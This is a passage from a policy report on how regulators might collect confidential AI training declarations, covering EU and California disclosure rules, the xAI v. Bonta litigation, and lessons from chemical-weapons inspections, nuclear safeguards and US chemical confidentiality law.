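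A company that fails to publish a proper summary risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission, enforcement could begin on 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models on the market before August 2025. The Commission's AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but not whether the developer trained on a particular work.

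### The EU's confidential file

The AI Act also requires developers to keep a technical file on each model, covering its compute, architecture and training data, and to give the file to regulators on request. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide that the Commission published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form for this purpose. Ticks beside each entry show whether it may go to the AI Office, national authorities, or the downstream firms that build products on the model.

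Downstream firms automatically receive the entries they need to use the model, such as the inputs it accepts, the general type of architecture and the kinds of data used to build it. Regulators have to request their entries, and may request only what they strictly need for the task at hand.

The form sets confidentiality field by field and uses size bands. The AI Office can obtain training compute to two significant figures and a figure for the parameter count, while national authorities get only the order of magnitude of the compute and a range for the parameter count. National authorities lose almost nothing by this rounding.

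Article 78 of the Act requires everyone who helps to apply the Act to respect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities must also keep the information they receive secure and delete it when they no longer need it. These duties apply to officials, so they do not stop a thief from targeting the regulator's copy. The Article also lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, if the two sides have an agreement to protect it. A developer might not trust all of those governments, even if it trusts the EU.

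The form is the closest thing to a training declaration now in force. It covers compute, tokens and parameters, so an official would know $C$ well. But it has no entry for the efficiency multiplier, so the official would have to guess $m$. It also has no separate figure for the RL budget, and it covers the developer's data selection only in general terms.

These files are meant to be confidential, and developers have published nothing from them. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, so there is hardly any record of how the arrangement works in practice. Developers do not have to use the form, because the Code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so both must show in some other way that they meet the transparency rules.

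### California's redactions

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They must publish a report with each new model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

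A developer may redact text where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, adds that the state must leave trade secrets out of its public reports. Sokhansanj thinks this makes trade-secret lawsuits less likely, at some cost to transparency.

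A marked redaction reveals more than silence because it shows that the developer is withholding something. In Dye's model, doubt about whether silent firms have anything to disclose protects them, and a developer that redacts a paragraph loses that protection. The unredacted copy, kept for five years, also makes the redaction rule somewhat enforceable, since an investigator could later compare the redacted text with the reason the developer gave.

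But redaction rarely matters for the training recipe, because the law does not require developers to disclose it. The reports cover release dates, intended uses, restrictions and, for large developers, risk assessments. This is close to Toner's recommendation that governments learn about a model from tests and leave the training details alone. About training, a reader can infer only that a covered model used more than $10^{26}$ operations, not how many more.

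### The twelve topics of AB 2013

California's other law, Assembly Bill 2013, took effect on the same day and has no exception for trade secrets. It requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. The statute lists twelve topics the summary must cover.

| Topic | Use for predicting capability |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | slight, without the share of each |
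| 2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose | slight |
| 3. Number of data points, in general ranges, with estimates for datasets that keep changing | slight, unless the range is narrow |
| 4. Types of data points | slight |
| 5. Whether the data include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material | none |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | none |
| 7. Whether they include personal information | none |
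| 8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information | none |
| 9. Cleaning and processing, and the reason for it | large if detailed, slight if general |
| 10. When the developer collected the data | slight; it helps to date the recipe |
| 11. When the developer first used the data | slight, for the same reason |
| 12. Whether the developer used synthetic data | some; it may point to a teacher model |

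The law doesn't define the ranges in the third topic, so a developer can choose its own. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, traced the bill through the legislature and found that industry objections led lawmakers to replace "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and to allow general ranges for its size. Lawmakers also added exemptions for some uses, such as operating aircraft.

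California's law covers AI systems released since January 2022, including free ones, and does not exempt small companies or open models (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). It contains no penalty of its own, and the state would probably enforce it through its general law on unfair competition.

OpenAI responded with a short document that describes the data behind all its systems together. It lists public data, partner data, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives 2018 as the approximate year collection began. Google posted one brief statement covering products from advertising and YouTube to its Gemini models. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every topic. Shen, Liu and colleagues concluded that none of the three disclosures was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to change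 how developers train their models.

The documents are even less useful for prediction. When a company describes all its systems at once, a reader can't tell its weakest model from its strongest. Even the shares of code, books and web pages, which the statute does not require, improved Liu and colleagues' predictions only modestly. The four sets of rules compare as follows on the seven fields of a declaration.

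| Field | EU public summary | EU confidential file | SB 53 report | AB 2013 summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | no | yes | only that it exceeds $10^{26}$ | no |
| Token count | one of three bands | yes | no | a range the developer chooses |
| Parameter count | no | yes | no | no |
| Architecture | no | general description | no | no |
| Data mixture | sources, no shares | sources and general account of selection | no | sources, no shares |
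| RL budget | no | no separate figure | no | no |
| Efficiency multiplier | no | no | no | no |

Shen, Liu and colleagues also point out that, for all the rows, outsiders have great difficulty checking a statement about training data by examining the finished model. A model can learn from a document without ever repeating it, and the same text may appear in several datasets. Better checks would require access to the data, or at least a way to ask whether it included a given document. AB 2013 requires only documentation, so the state mostly has to trust what a developer says unless someone who supplied or labelled the data complains.

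### xAI's case against the law

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The next day it published a limited summary that, by its own account, revealed no trade secrets. In January it asked the court to block enforcement while the case proceeded. xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes three constitutional arguments, of which the claim about trade secrets is the most relevant to training declarations.

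xAI says it holds trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, in their sizes and in the methods it uses to clean them. It gives the example of legal text. Most developers would take judgments from court websites, but one that also used a less obvious source, such as the legal site Justia, might train a better model. If rivals learned of that source, they would collect the same data.

xAI's three trade-secret claims are not equally convincing. xAI probably considers its data sources valuable, since even open-weight developers keep theirs secret. The claim about dataset size is weaker, because AB 2013 accepts ranges and does not require the parameter count, without which a token count reveals little. Cleaning methods would be very valuable to a rival, but a developer may not have to disclose them in any detail. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026)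 points out that a company with a clever new filtering rule could state that it filters its data without revealing the rule.

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair payment. xAI argues that the law is an outright seizure because publication completely destroys a trade secret. Hattingh knows of no case won on that argument. xAI's fallback argument is that the law is a "regulatory taking", a rule that harms property so badly that it amounts to a seizure. Courts decide such claims by weighing the economic damage, the purpose of the rule and whether the owner could reasonably have expected to keep the property.

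On that last point, xAI says it began investing in early 2023, nearly a year before a legislator introduced the bill. Hattingh replies that American law has always balanced commercial secrecy against the public's interest in information, and that the field was too new for anyone to have a settled expectation about summaries of AI training data. California already requires disclosures about cleaning products, cookware and pesticides.

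xAI also points out that the law gives it no way to mark information as confidential, and that courts handling copyright suits do. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, for example, a judge issued an order protecting OpenAI's training data while the other side inspected it. xAI cites the order as evidence that such data are valuable secrets. It is equally good evidence that an outsider can examine them without publishing them.

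xAI's second argument is that California is violating its right to free speech by forcing it to publish statements against its will. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. xAI adds that consumers care how a model performs and would learn nothing useful from a list of datasets, so only its competitors would have a use for one.

Third, xAI argues that the law is too vague to obey because a company cannot know whether a "high-level summary" means 100 words or 100 pages. This is in tension with its trade-secret argument, because xAI would have little to lose by complying if 100 words were enough.

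### The ruling of March 2026

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he first accepted that xAI could sue, because it had only partly complied with the law and the state would not rule out enforcing it against the company.

The trade-secret claim failed for lack of detail. xAI described what AI companies generally do and why their data might be valuable, but did not say that its own datasets were unusual in source or size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. It also conceded that many AI companies use overlapping datasets. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals". Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, so xAI can try again with better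 evidence.

When a company has to describe a secret in order to protect it, American courts regularly let it file the description under seal, so that only the judge and the opposing lawyers read it. A regulator could likewise ask a developer that claims confidentiality for a field to explain under seal what is secret about it.

xAI came closest on free speech. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny when a law makes a company speak directly to the public, which means the state must show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. They are more lenient with commercial speech, the kind that informs people about a product they might buy. Bernal thought AB 2013 probably fell into that category and applied an intermediate test, under which the law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no broader than necessary. He did not believe that no consumer could use the information,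 but he had too little evidence to decide whether the law was broader than it needed to be. He therefore found "a distinct possibility of prevailing", in the words quoted by MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). An injunction requires more than that.

xAI has a point about consumers if the question is how capable a model is, since a few benchmark scores would be far more informative than the twelve topics. Many buyers have other questions, such as whether the developer trained on personal data or copyrighted books, and for those the summary is at least relevant.

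Bernal rejected the vagueness argument at this stage, partly because xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Its opening brief in May called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. The company again asked for strict scrutiny and repeated its claims about vagueness and trade secrets. In a later reply it added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

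California answered that the summaries are ordinary factual statements about a product that help people compare systems and see where biases might come from. It also said that xAI still had not identified a particular trade secret the company would have to publish.

Outside groups supported the state. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares the summary to an ingredient label. It asks the court to go further than Bernal did and apply the lenient test that American courts use for factual, uncontroversial statements about products. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also supports a relaxed test, arguing that a few large companies control what the public can find out about AI systems.

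The court heard the case on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The question is fair because the statute's list of topics is open-ended. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the duty to publish remains in force. Bernal has paused the rest of the case, so even a win for xAI would bring only temporary relief and leave the constitutional questions for later.

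The same court ruled in another dispute over compelled disclosure that month. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the court let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. The judges could likewise allow some of the disclosures AB 2013 requires and block others, though the two laws differ in many ways.

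### Monsanto and the promise of secrecy

The leading case on trade secrets as property is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1984. Monsanto, a chemical company, had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data to register its pesticides for sale. Monsanto sued after Congress allowed the EPA to publish much of this kind of data and to use it when considering competitors' applications. The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property. It then divided the data by submission date, because Congress had changed the secrecy rules over the years.

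| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said about secrecy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | no specific promise | no taking |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | the EPA would not disclose data marked as trade secrets | a taking, if the EPA disclosed the data or used them for rivals without adequate payment |
| After 30 September 1978 | the EPA could disclose health and safety data | no taking |

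The Court based its decision on what Monsanto could reasonably expect when it handed the data over. Before 1972, Monsanto had only a general law that punished officials for leaking trade secrets, which the Court did not consider a promise. Between 1972 and 1978, it had an explicit promise of confidentiality. After 1978, it knew the terms and submitted data anyway because it wanted permission to sell. The Court also refused to stop the EPA in advance, since Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards.

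xAI's position differs from Monsanto's in the middle period, because California never promised it anything about its datasets. The company relies instead on the general protection that state and federal law give to trade secrets. It also says that California offers no way to claim compensation. Its best argument may be the date. Sokhansanj notes that AB 2013 covers models released before the law existed, which strengthens a taking claim compared with a rule announced in advance. A developer can decide not to sell its next model in California, but it cannot undo the release of an old one.

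California wants to make disclosure a condition of access to its market, as the EPA did with pesticides. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) weakens that comparison. The Supreme Court held that the government could not treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that growers must give up part of their crop to receive. It distinguished *Monsanto*, the pesticide case, as one about hazardous products. A court might compare a chatbot with either product. The developer of a model that could help someone make a weapon would be in a weaker position than the developer of a harmless one.

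xAI also relies on *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which another federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law on cigarettes. The law required manufacturers to give the state a list of each brand's ingredients, which the state could then publish. This is an awkward precedent for anyone who defends AB 2013 as an ingredient label. The Massachusetts lists were much more detailed, though, because a competitor could have used them to help copy a brand. Tobacco companies had already been giving the federal government a combined list that did not show which ingredients went into which brand. The EU's template relies on a similar kind of aggregation when it adds up data sizes across all sources.

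### Lessons for confidential filings

Even a complete victory for xAI on trade secrets would not rule out confidential declarations. Its argument depends on publication ending the secret, which a filing read only by a regulator does not do. Hattingh suggests that disclosure to regulators might meet some of the public interest with less harm to developers. If the courts side with xAI, lawmakers will have more reason to choose confidential filings over public ones.

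The free-speech argument is harder to limit. Bernal treated AB 2013 as a message to the public and distinguished it from a report to the government, which suggests that courts would judge reports more leniently. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to reports that social media companies had to send to the state, which planned to publish them. A filing that the state kept secret would look quite different from those reports.

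xAI itself has not been consistent about which rules it can accept. Its motion contrasted AB 2013 unfavourably with laws under which officials decide case by case whether the public needs a particular secret. An Oregon law on drug prices works roughly like that, and the Ninth Circuit upheld it in 2025. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) nevertheless backs the drug industry's request that the Supreme Court take up the Oregon case. So a government should not assume that developers who object to public disclosure would welcome a narrower rule.

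*Monsanto* suggests that the wording of the promise matters a great deal. A regulator that promises to keep a developer's data mixture secret may have to pay if a later government publishes it. If the regulator instead announces a schedule at the start, with the RL compute figure public on the model's release and broad data shares after two years, developers know the terms when they file, as Monsanto did after 1978. For the same reason, if the regulator might one day pass figures to an allied government or a treaty body, its rules should mention this before the first developer files.

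A regulator also cannot easily fix a bad disclosure rule later. If it collected declarations under a promise of permanent secrecy, it can change the terms for new filings, but the old ones stay protected. This matters most for filtering rules, which keep their value longest.

These are American doctrines, and they protect a company against its own government. The remedy in *Monsanto* was money, paid after the disclosure. Money may satisfy a firm that has lost sales, but it would not restore a military advantage once a rival state had read how the model was trained.

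## Treaty and chemical regulation records: declaring to an inspector without informing competitors

Chemical companies have declared their production to foreign inspectors since 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. The treaty bans chemical weapons, but many of the ingredients also go into ordinary products, so member states collect declarations from their companies and send them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW employs inspectors from dozens of countries, including countries where the companies' competitors are based. Its work provides almost three decades of evidence about what a neutral body can do with commercial secrets. Nuclear inspectors and America's chemical regulator have records of their own.

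### What a chemical company declares

The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how much commercial use they have. *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections* (Brock, 2000) gives an example of each. Schedule 1 includes the nerve agent sarin, which has almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. Schedule 3 includes phosphorus trichloride, which manufacturers use to make insecticides and a weapons programme could use to make sarin.

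Companies make Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk and compete on price, so their output figures are commercially sensitive. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, any site that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year must declare it. The annex separately specifies what information other member states may receive on request.

| Field | Goes to the OPCW | Other states can request it |
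|---|---|---|
| Site, owner and address | yes | yes |
| Plant's main activities | yes | yes |
| Plant's exact building | yes | no |
| Name of the chemical | yes | yes |
| Amount produced | as a range | no |
| Purpose of production | yes | no |

The company gives one of five ranges: 30 to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, or more than 100,000. The lowest range ends at 200 tonnes because a site above that level is liable to inspection. For a site that makes one such chemical, the range is therefore enough to determine whether the site is liable, without an exact figure. The EU's size bands for training data are not tied to a legal threshold in this way.

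The ranges don't always hide a company's output, because each state also declares a national total for each chemical, as a quantity rather than a range. If a country has only one producer, its national total is that company's output. A treaty on AI would have this problem immediately, since few countries have more than one or two developers capable of training the strongest models.

Inspectors can work with such rough figures because they also visit the sites. At a Schedule 3 site they check that the activities match the declaration and, above all, that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals. They give 120 hours' notice, normally stay no longer than 24 hours and come at most twice a year.

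### How the OPCW handles secrets

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* tells inspectors to request only the information they need, and not to record anything they happen to see that is unrelated to compliance. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to read its confidential information. It can also refuse particular inspectors, as the United States has done with Cubans and Iranians.

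The OPCW sorts confidential information into three levels. OPCW (2008) guidance for governments describes them roughly as follows.

| Level | Harm if someone leaks it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | some harm to a state or company | routine correspondence, general reports |
| Protected | possibly substantial damage | unpublished production methods, inspection reports |
| Highly Protected | serious damage | samples, process diagrams, lists of customers and what each one bought |

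States choose the confidentiality level of their own declarations. Inspectors can read the most sensitive papers, such as process diagrams, at the plant and leave them there. When confidential papers go to The Hague, a diplomat delivers them by appointment to two staff members in a particular room. The OPCW asks governments not to send them by email, post or courier.

This system has two limits that would worry an AI developer. First, the confidentiality annex requires the OPCW to pass on the declarations that member states need to be sure of one another's compliance. Each state must then protect them, but the OPCW cannot make it do so. Second, under the annex the organisation is not liable for leaks by its staff. It can discipline an employee and, in a serious case, waive the employee's immunity so that a court can act. But a company that lost a valuable process would have no claim against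 the OPCW like the one Monsanto had against the American government.

### Managed access, step by step

Routine inspections cover sites that companies have declared. The treaty also allows challenge inspections, in which one state accuses another and inspectors can go to any site, including a military base. Part X of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, which covers challenge inspections, contains the fullest rules for managed access.

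1. The accusing state names the site and the suspected violation. The OPCW tells the accused state where the site is at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. Nobody from either country may be on the team.
2. The two sides settle the boundary of the site. Meanwhile the host records every vehicle that leaves, and the inspectors take over this watch when they arrive.
3. The host briefs the team and points out what it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the accusation.
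4. The team writes a plan, and the two sides negotiate which rooms, records and samples it covers.
5. The host may shield sensitive items. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, admit only one inspector to a room, or limit a laboratory test to whether a listed chemical is present.
6. For everything it shields, the host must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is not hiding a violation. It might lift part of a cover, or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

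The host can also ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings. If $k$ of $N$ buildings contain something forbidden and inspectors pick $n$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

$$P = 1 - \binom{N-k}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

Inspectors who visit five of 20 buildings at random would find a single bad building 25% of the time and at least one of three bad buildings 60% of the time. The same arithmetic works for training records. If a developer had falsified 50 of 1,000 log segments, an inspector who read 50 at random would have about a 93% chance of reading at least one false segment, while seeing only a twentieth of the log. The inspector would still have to recognise it as false, and even a twentieth of the log could reveal a trade secret that appears throughout.

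The inspection timetable suits chemical weapons better than AI. The host has up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country before it must let them into the site. A nerve agent leaves traces in drains and on walls, and inspectors watching the gates may notice a lorry removing evidence. An AI developer could alter its logs within minutes, so an AI treaty would need records the developer had sealed before anyone became suspicious.

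When Tucker published *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* in 2002, no country had used challenge inspections except in trials. The United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations without requesting an inspection. Tucker expected any decision to request one to depend partly on politics, the need to protect intelligence sources and fear of a retaliatory request. Several countries had run trial inspections on themselves. British officials concluded from theirs that inspectors could have some form of access to any building, however sensitive, and that inspectors became suspicious of hosts who were too helpful. Because these trials were rehearsals among colleagues, they are better evidence about procedure than about how a state with something to hide would behave.

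### Experience at the plants

The evidence from routine inspections is stronger. Brock reported to Congress that the first seven American companies inspected all thought they had protected their secrets while satisfying the inspectors. One moved barrels of unrelated chemicals into a locked storeroom. Another covered sections of pipe labeled with their contents. Some wrote summary sheets because the raw production data would have revealed too much. Government escorts stayed with the inspectors throughout, and an FBI officer attended to watch for spying.

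Six years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that hosts the inspectors, reviewed 67 American inspections in *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006). The bureau had been able to demonstrate compliance at every site. The average cost to a company was about $24,000, 55% less than the bureau had forecast. In the first 18 months, the two sides disagreed over how much of a site inspectors could enter, but they resolved these disputes with clearer definitions and tours of the whole site.

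The bureau had also prepared for sampling, the most intrusive step, with "blinding" software that limits what the analysis reveals. Inspectors had taken samples at industrial sites only twice worldwide, both times at the host's request. So the record of secrets being kept comes largely from inspections without sampling, the step most likely to expose them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* warns that officials will not treat a company's information as confidential unless the company has identified it as confidential.

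All of this relies on companies' own impressions. A chemical company might never find out that a competitor had learned something from an inspector, and the first seven companies had been through the process only months earlier. Still, American industry had expected much worse. At a Senate hearing in 1997, recorded in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, opponents of the treaty warned that foreign competitors would use it for industrial espionage. In 1993, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, had called the conflict between verification and trade secrets unavoidable but thought companies could reduce it by preparing.

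The chemical industry as a whole has continued to support the treaty. According to the Istituto Affari Internazionali, Western chemical associations supported it in principle during the negotiations while insisting on protection for business secrets, and they met the negotiators regularly. The global industry body, ICCA (2023), restated its support and welcomed its standing invitation to address member states. Chemical makers had an obvious interest in keeping the public from associating their products with poison gas. AI developers may not see a treaty the same way.

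### The leaks at The Hague

The OPCW has had serious leaks, but the ones on record concerned the war in Syria. In 2019 an unauthorised engineering assessment of an alleged chemical attack at Douma appeared on a website. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) found that two former inspectors had broken the rules. One had given university professors a USB drive of Highly Protected documents, and had used a personal Gmail account to work with them. The other had kept discussing secret material with former colleagues after leaving the organisation. The investigators could not establish who had sent the assessment to the website, and both inspectors refused to cooperate.

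Both men had signed secrecy agreements. The OPCW promised more training and a review of its rules, but it could do little else once the document was public. The case suggests that the risk of a leak is greatest when a staff member disagrees with the organisation and thinks the public should know. An AI inspectorate would probably employ people with strong views about whether AI is dangerous.

Member states are another source of leaks. *Denying the Obvious*, on the blog Al-Bab, recounts how Russian agents tried to break into the OPCW's wireless network in 2018, when Russia was a member of the organisation. Russia also obtained a confidential Swiss laboratory report on the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal, and its foreign minister quoted from it at a news conference. A neutral holder of training recipes would have to expect similar behaviour from its most important members.

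### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its standard agreement requires it to protect commercial and industrial secrets and to ask for no more information than it needs. If a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, the IAEA can examine the drawings in that country instead of taking a copy to Vienna.

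The Additional Protocol, a later agreement that many states have accepted, gives inspectors wider access. It was developed because earlier inspections had failed in Iraq. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* explains that yearly visits to declared sites had almost entirely missed a large secret weapons programme there, which inspections uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. States under the protocol also declare related activities, including exports of specialised equipment, which they report every quarter, according to *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2021), a guide from the NNSA, the American nuclear security agency.

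Under the Additional Protocol, a state can request managed access to protect commercially sensitive information or to prevent the spread of information that would help others build weapons. The arrangement must still let the IAEA establish credibly that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activity. The U.S. Code also bars inspectors from examining financial data unless the Protocol requires it.

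Uranium enrichment is the closest nuclear parallel to a training run. The design of a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, is a valuable trade secret and could help a country build a bomb. In the early 1980s the countries with centrifuge technology agreed with the IAEA that inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, but only a limited number of times a year and along set routes. Inspectors can check how enriched the uranium is without learning how the machine works. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s, got them by working for a Dutch contractor, not through an inspection.

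Inspectors can verify enrichment because it is a physical property of the output that an instrument can measure. Outsiders can also test the output of a finished AI model, but during training a verifier has nothing comparable to measure.

### Two failures: biological weapons and Iraq

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits, and the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials said that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk while doing little to detect violations. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, they thought it offered too little transparency and too little security. Daley also attributes its failure to disputes over biological defence research and export controls, so commercial secrecy was only one of the reasons.

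Drug companies had a better case for worrying about inspections than chemical companies did. Brock told Congress that a drug sample may be enough to give a competitor an advantage. A company can hide a pipe's label from an inspector looking for nerve agent, but a biologist checking whether a fermenter holds a vaccine or a pathogen may have to examine the organism the company spent years developing. A neutral body's promise of secrecy protects a company less when inspectors have to handle the secret to do their job. Inspecting AI training is more like inspecting a drug company than a bulk chemical plant.

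Inspectors in Iraq had extraordinary access, but their ties to governments were a problem. The UN Special Commission, which searched for Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes from 1991, borrowed most of its experts and much of its equipment from governments. In 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used the commission's teams as cover for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, without the commission's knowledge. The inspectors had already left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let inspectors back until 2002.

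The Security Council replaced the commission with a body whose inspectors worked under UN contracts instead of for their home governments. That was sensible, but doing the same for AI would be expensive because most of the people who could understand a training recipe work for a handful of companies in two countries. An AI inspectorate would repeat the commission's mistake if it borrowed experts from those companies, and it would have to match their pay to hire them permanently.

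Iraq's experience also shows why a host's suspicion can be reasonable even when inspectors are honest. Iraq could have read every report the commission wrote and still not have found the listening equipment. Daley proposes that an AI monitoring system should let the inspected side check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, a property Daley calls filterability. Chemical inspections offer a limited version, since the inspectors show the host their draft findings before they leave.

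### Secret chemicals in American law

A domestic regulator has a simpler task because it does not serve rival states. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, American companies notify the EPA about new chemicals before making them, and may mark parts of these notices as confidential. The agency reads the full notice, but the public sees only the unmarked parts. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that about 95% of notices for new chemicals contained information marked confidential. Marking took almost no effort, and the agency rarely challenged it.

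Congress changed this in 2016. According to the Environmental Defense Fund (2018), a campaign group, companies must now justify most claims when they submit them. A few kinds of information need no justification, including manufacturing processes, suppliers and customers, exact production volumes, and the identity of a chemical not yet on sale. The EPA must review claims for the identity of chemicals already on the market. It also checks every fourth submission that contains other claims.

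If the agency accepts that a chemical's identity is secret, it publishes a generic name, such as "alkylphenol", and a unique identifier. The public learns the chemical's family and can use the identifier to find other documents about it. An AI regulator could similarly label an undisclosed training method, so that outsiders could see when a developer used the same method in several models.

Figures on the outcomes of the claims come from the law firm Bergeson & Campbell (for 2019), an EPA page saved in January 2021, and the current version of the EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*.

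| Decisions up to | Approved | Denied | Partly approved | Share fully approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | 523 | 5 | 34 | 93% |
| January 2021 | 882 | 602 | 97 | 56% |
| April 2025 | 6,483 | 3,042 | 1,168 | 61% |

The first row leaves out ten denials that companies could still appeal. The EPA also began counting each chemical separately in August 2021, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others. Even so, only the early reviews look like a formality. The Environmental Defense Fund examined 667 early decisions and found that the EPA had explained 608 of its approvals with the same sentence. Since then, the EPA has rejected more than a quarter of the cases outright, and companies have withdrawn their claims in another 573.

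Companies will claim more secrecy than they can justify if nobody checks, but checking is slow. The law gives the EPA 90 days for each review, yet by April 2025 it had issued final decisions in 10,693 of the 25,027 cases it had received. An AI regulator should be able to manage the volume, since it would have far fewer declarations to read, perhaps dozens a year, but they would be harder to judge. An EPA chemist can search the literature to see whether a compound is already public, while an AI regulator would need an unusually well-informed researcher to tell whether a filtering rule is secret or already used by every leading developer.

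American chemical rules let companies claim confidentiality for some categories of information without justification. Applied to AI, two of these categories, "manufacturing processes" and "exact production volumes", would cover nearly the whole training recipe and the exact token count. A regulator that copied the rules would receive this information but could almost never publish it. That is acceptable for chemicals because health and safety studies generally do not get the same protection. The AI equivalent would be to keep the recipe confidential and publish the results of capability tests.

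### Tonnes and recipes

The chemical record is encouraging for any rule that concerns only quantity. If a company finds a cheaper way to make 500 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride, the 500 tonnes are just as dangerous, so inspectors have no reason to examine its process, which is a trade secret. An AI treaty that limited raw training compute could copy most of this system. Developers would declare their compute in ranges, with one boundary set at the limit, and inspectors would visit to check power and chip records while everything else stayed covered.

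The limit would lose its meaning as training methods improved, whereas a tonne of a listed chemical is as dangerous as it was in 1997. A treaty meant to limit capability would have to require developers to disclose their training recipes, the kind of information chemical inspectors are trained to ignore.

The second difference is what an inspector can take away. A process diagram is hard to memorise, and a competitor who had one would still need the plant and the skill to run it. By contrast, RAND's specialists worried about AI secrets that someone could pass on in a conversation. Secrecy agreements forbid inspectors to disclose what they have learned, but an inspector who later joins a rival developer can use an idea without telling anyone.

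Five years of secrecy would at least be long enough to protect most techniques. By the earlier formula for the life of a secret, even a tenfold improvement equals only about two years of ordinary progress. Barring inspectors from working for developers for two or three years after they leave would therefore do more than a longer secrecy agreement, although it would make inspectors harder to recruit.

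The blinding software is probably the best idea to borrow. Because the treaty lists the forbidden chemicals, the instrument can report only whether a sample contains one of them and hide everything else. The equivalent test for AI would be whether a run's effective compute exceeds a limit, but no instrument can yet determine that unless a person or trusted program works out the efficiency multiplier from the recipe.

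## Neutral assessors of AI companies: access, redaction and escrow

Anyone who works out an efficiency multiplier must first read the training recipe. Since the autumn of 2026, a few outsiders have come close to reading such recipes inside the largest American AI companies. They belong to private organisations that don't operate under a treaty, and they mostly study whether models are safe, not how capable a training run should make them. But their first months show how a company responds when an outsider reads its training records and wants to publish a conclusion.

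### Promises and contracts

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees, an arrangement the industry calls embedded evaluation. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI also endorsed "editorial independence".

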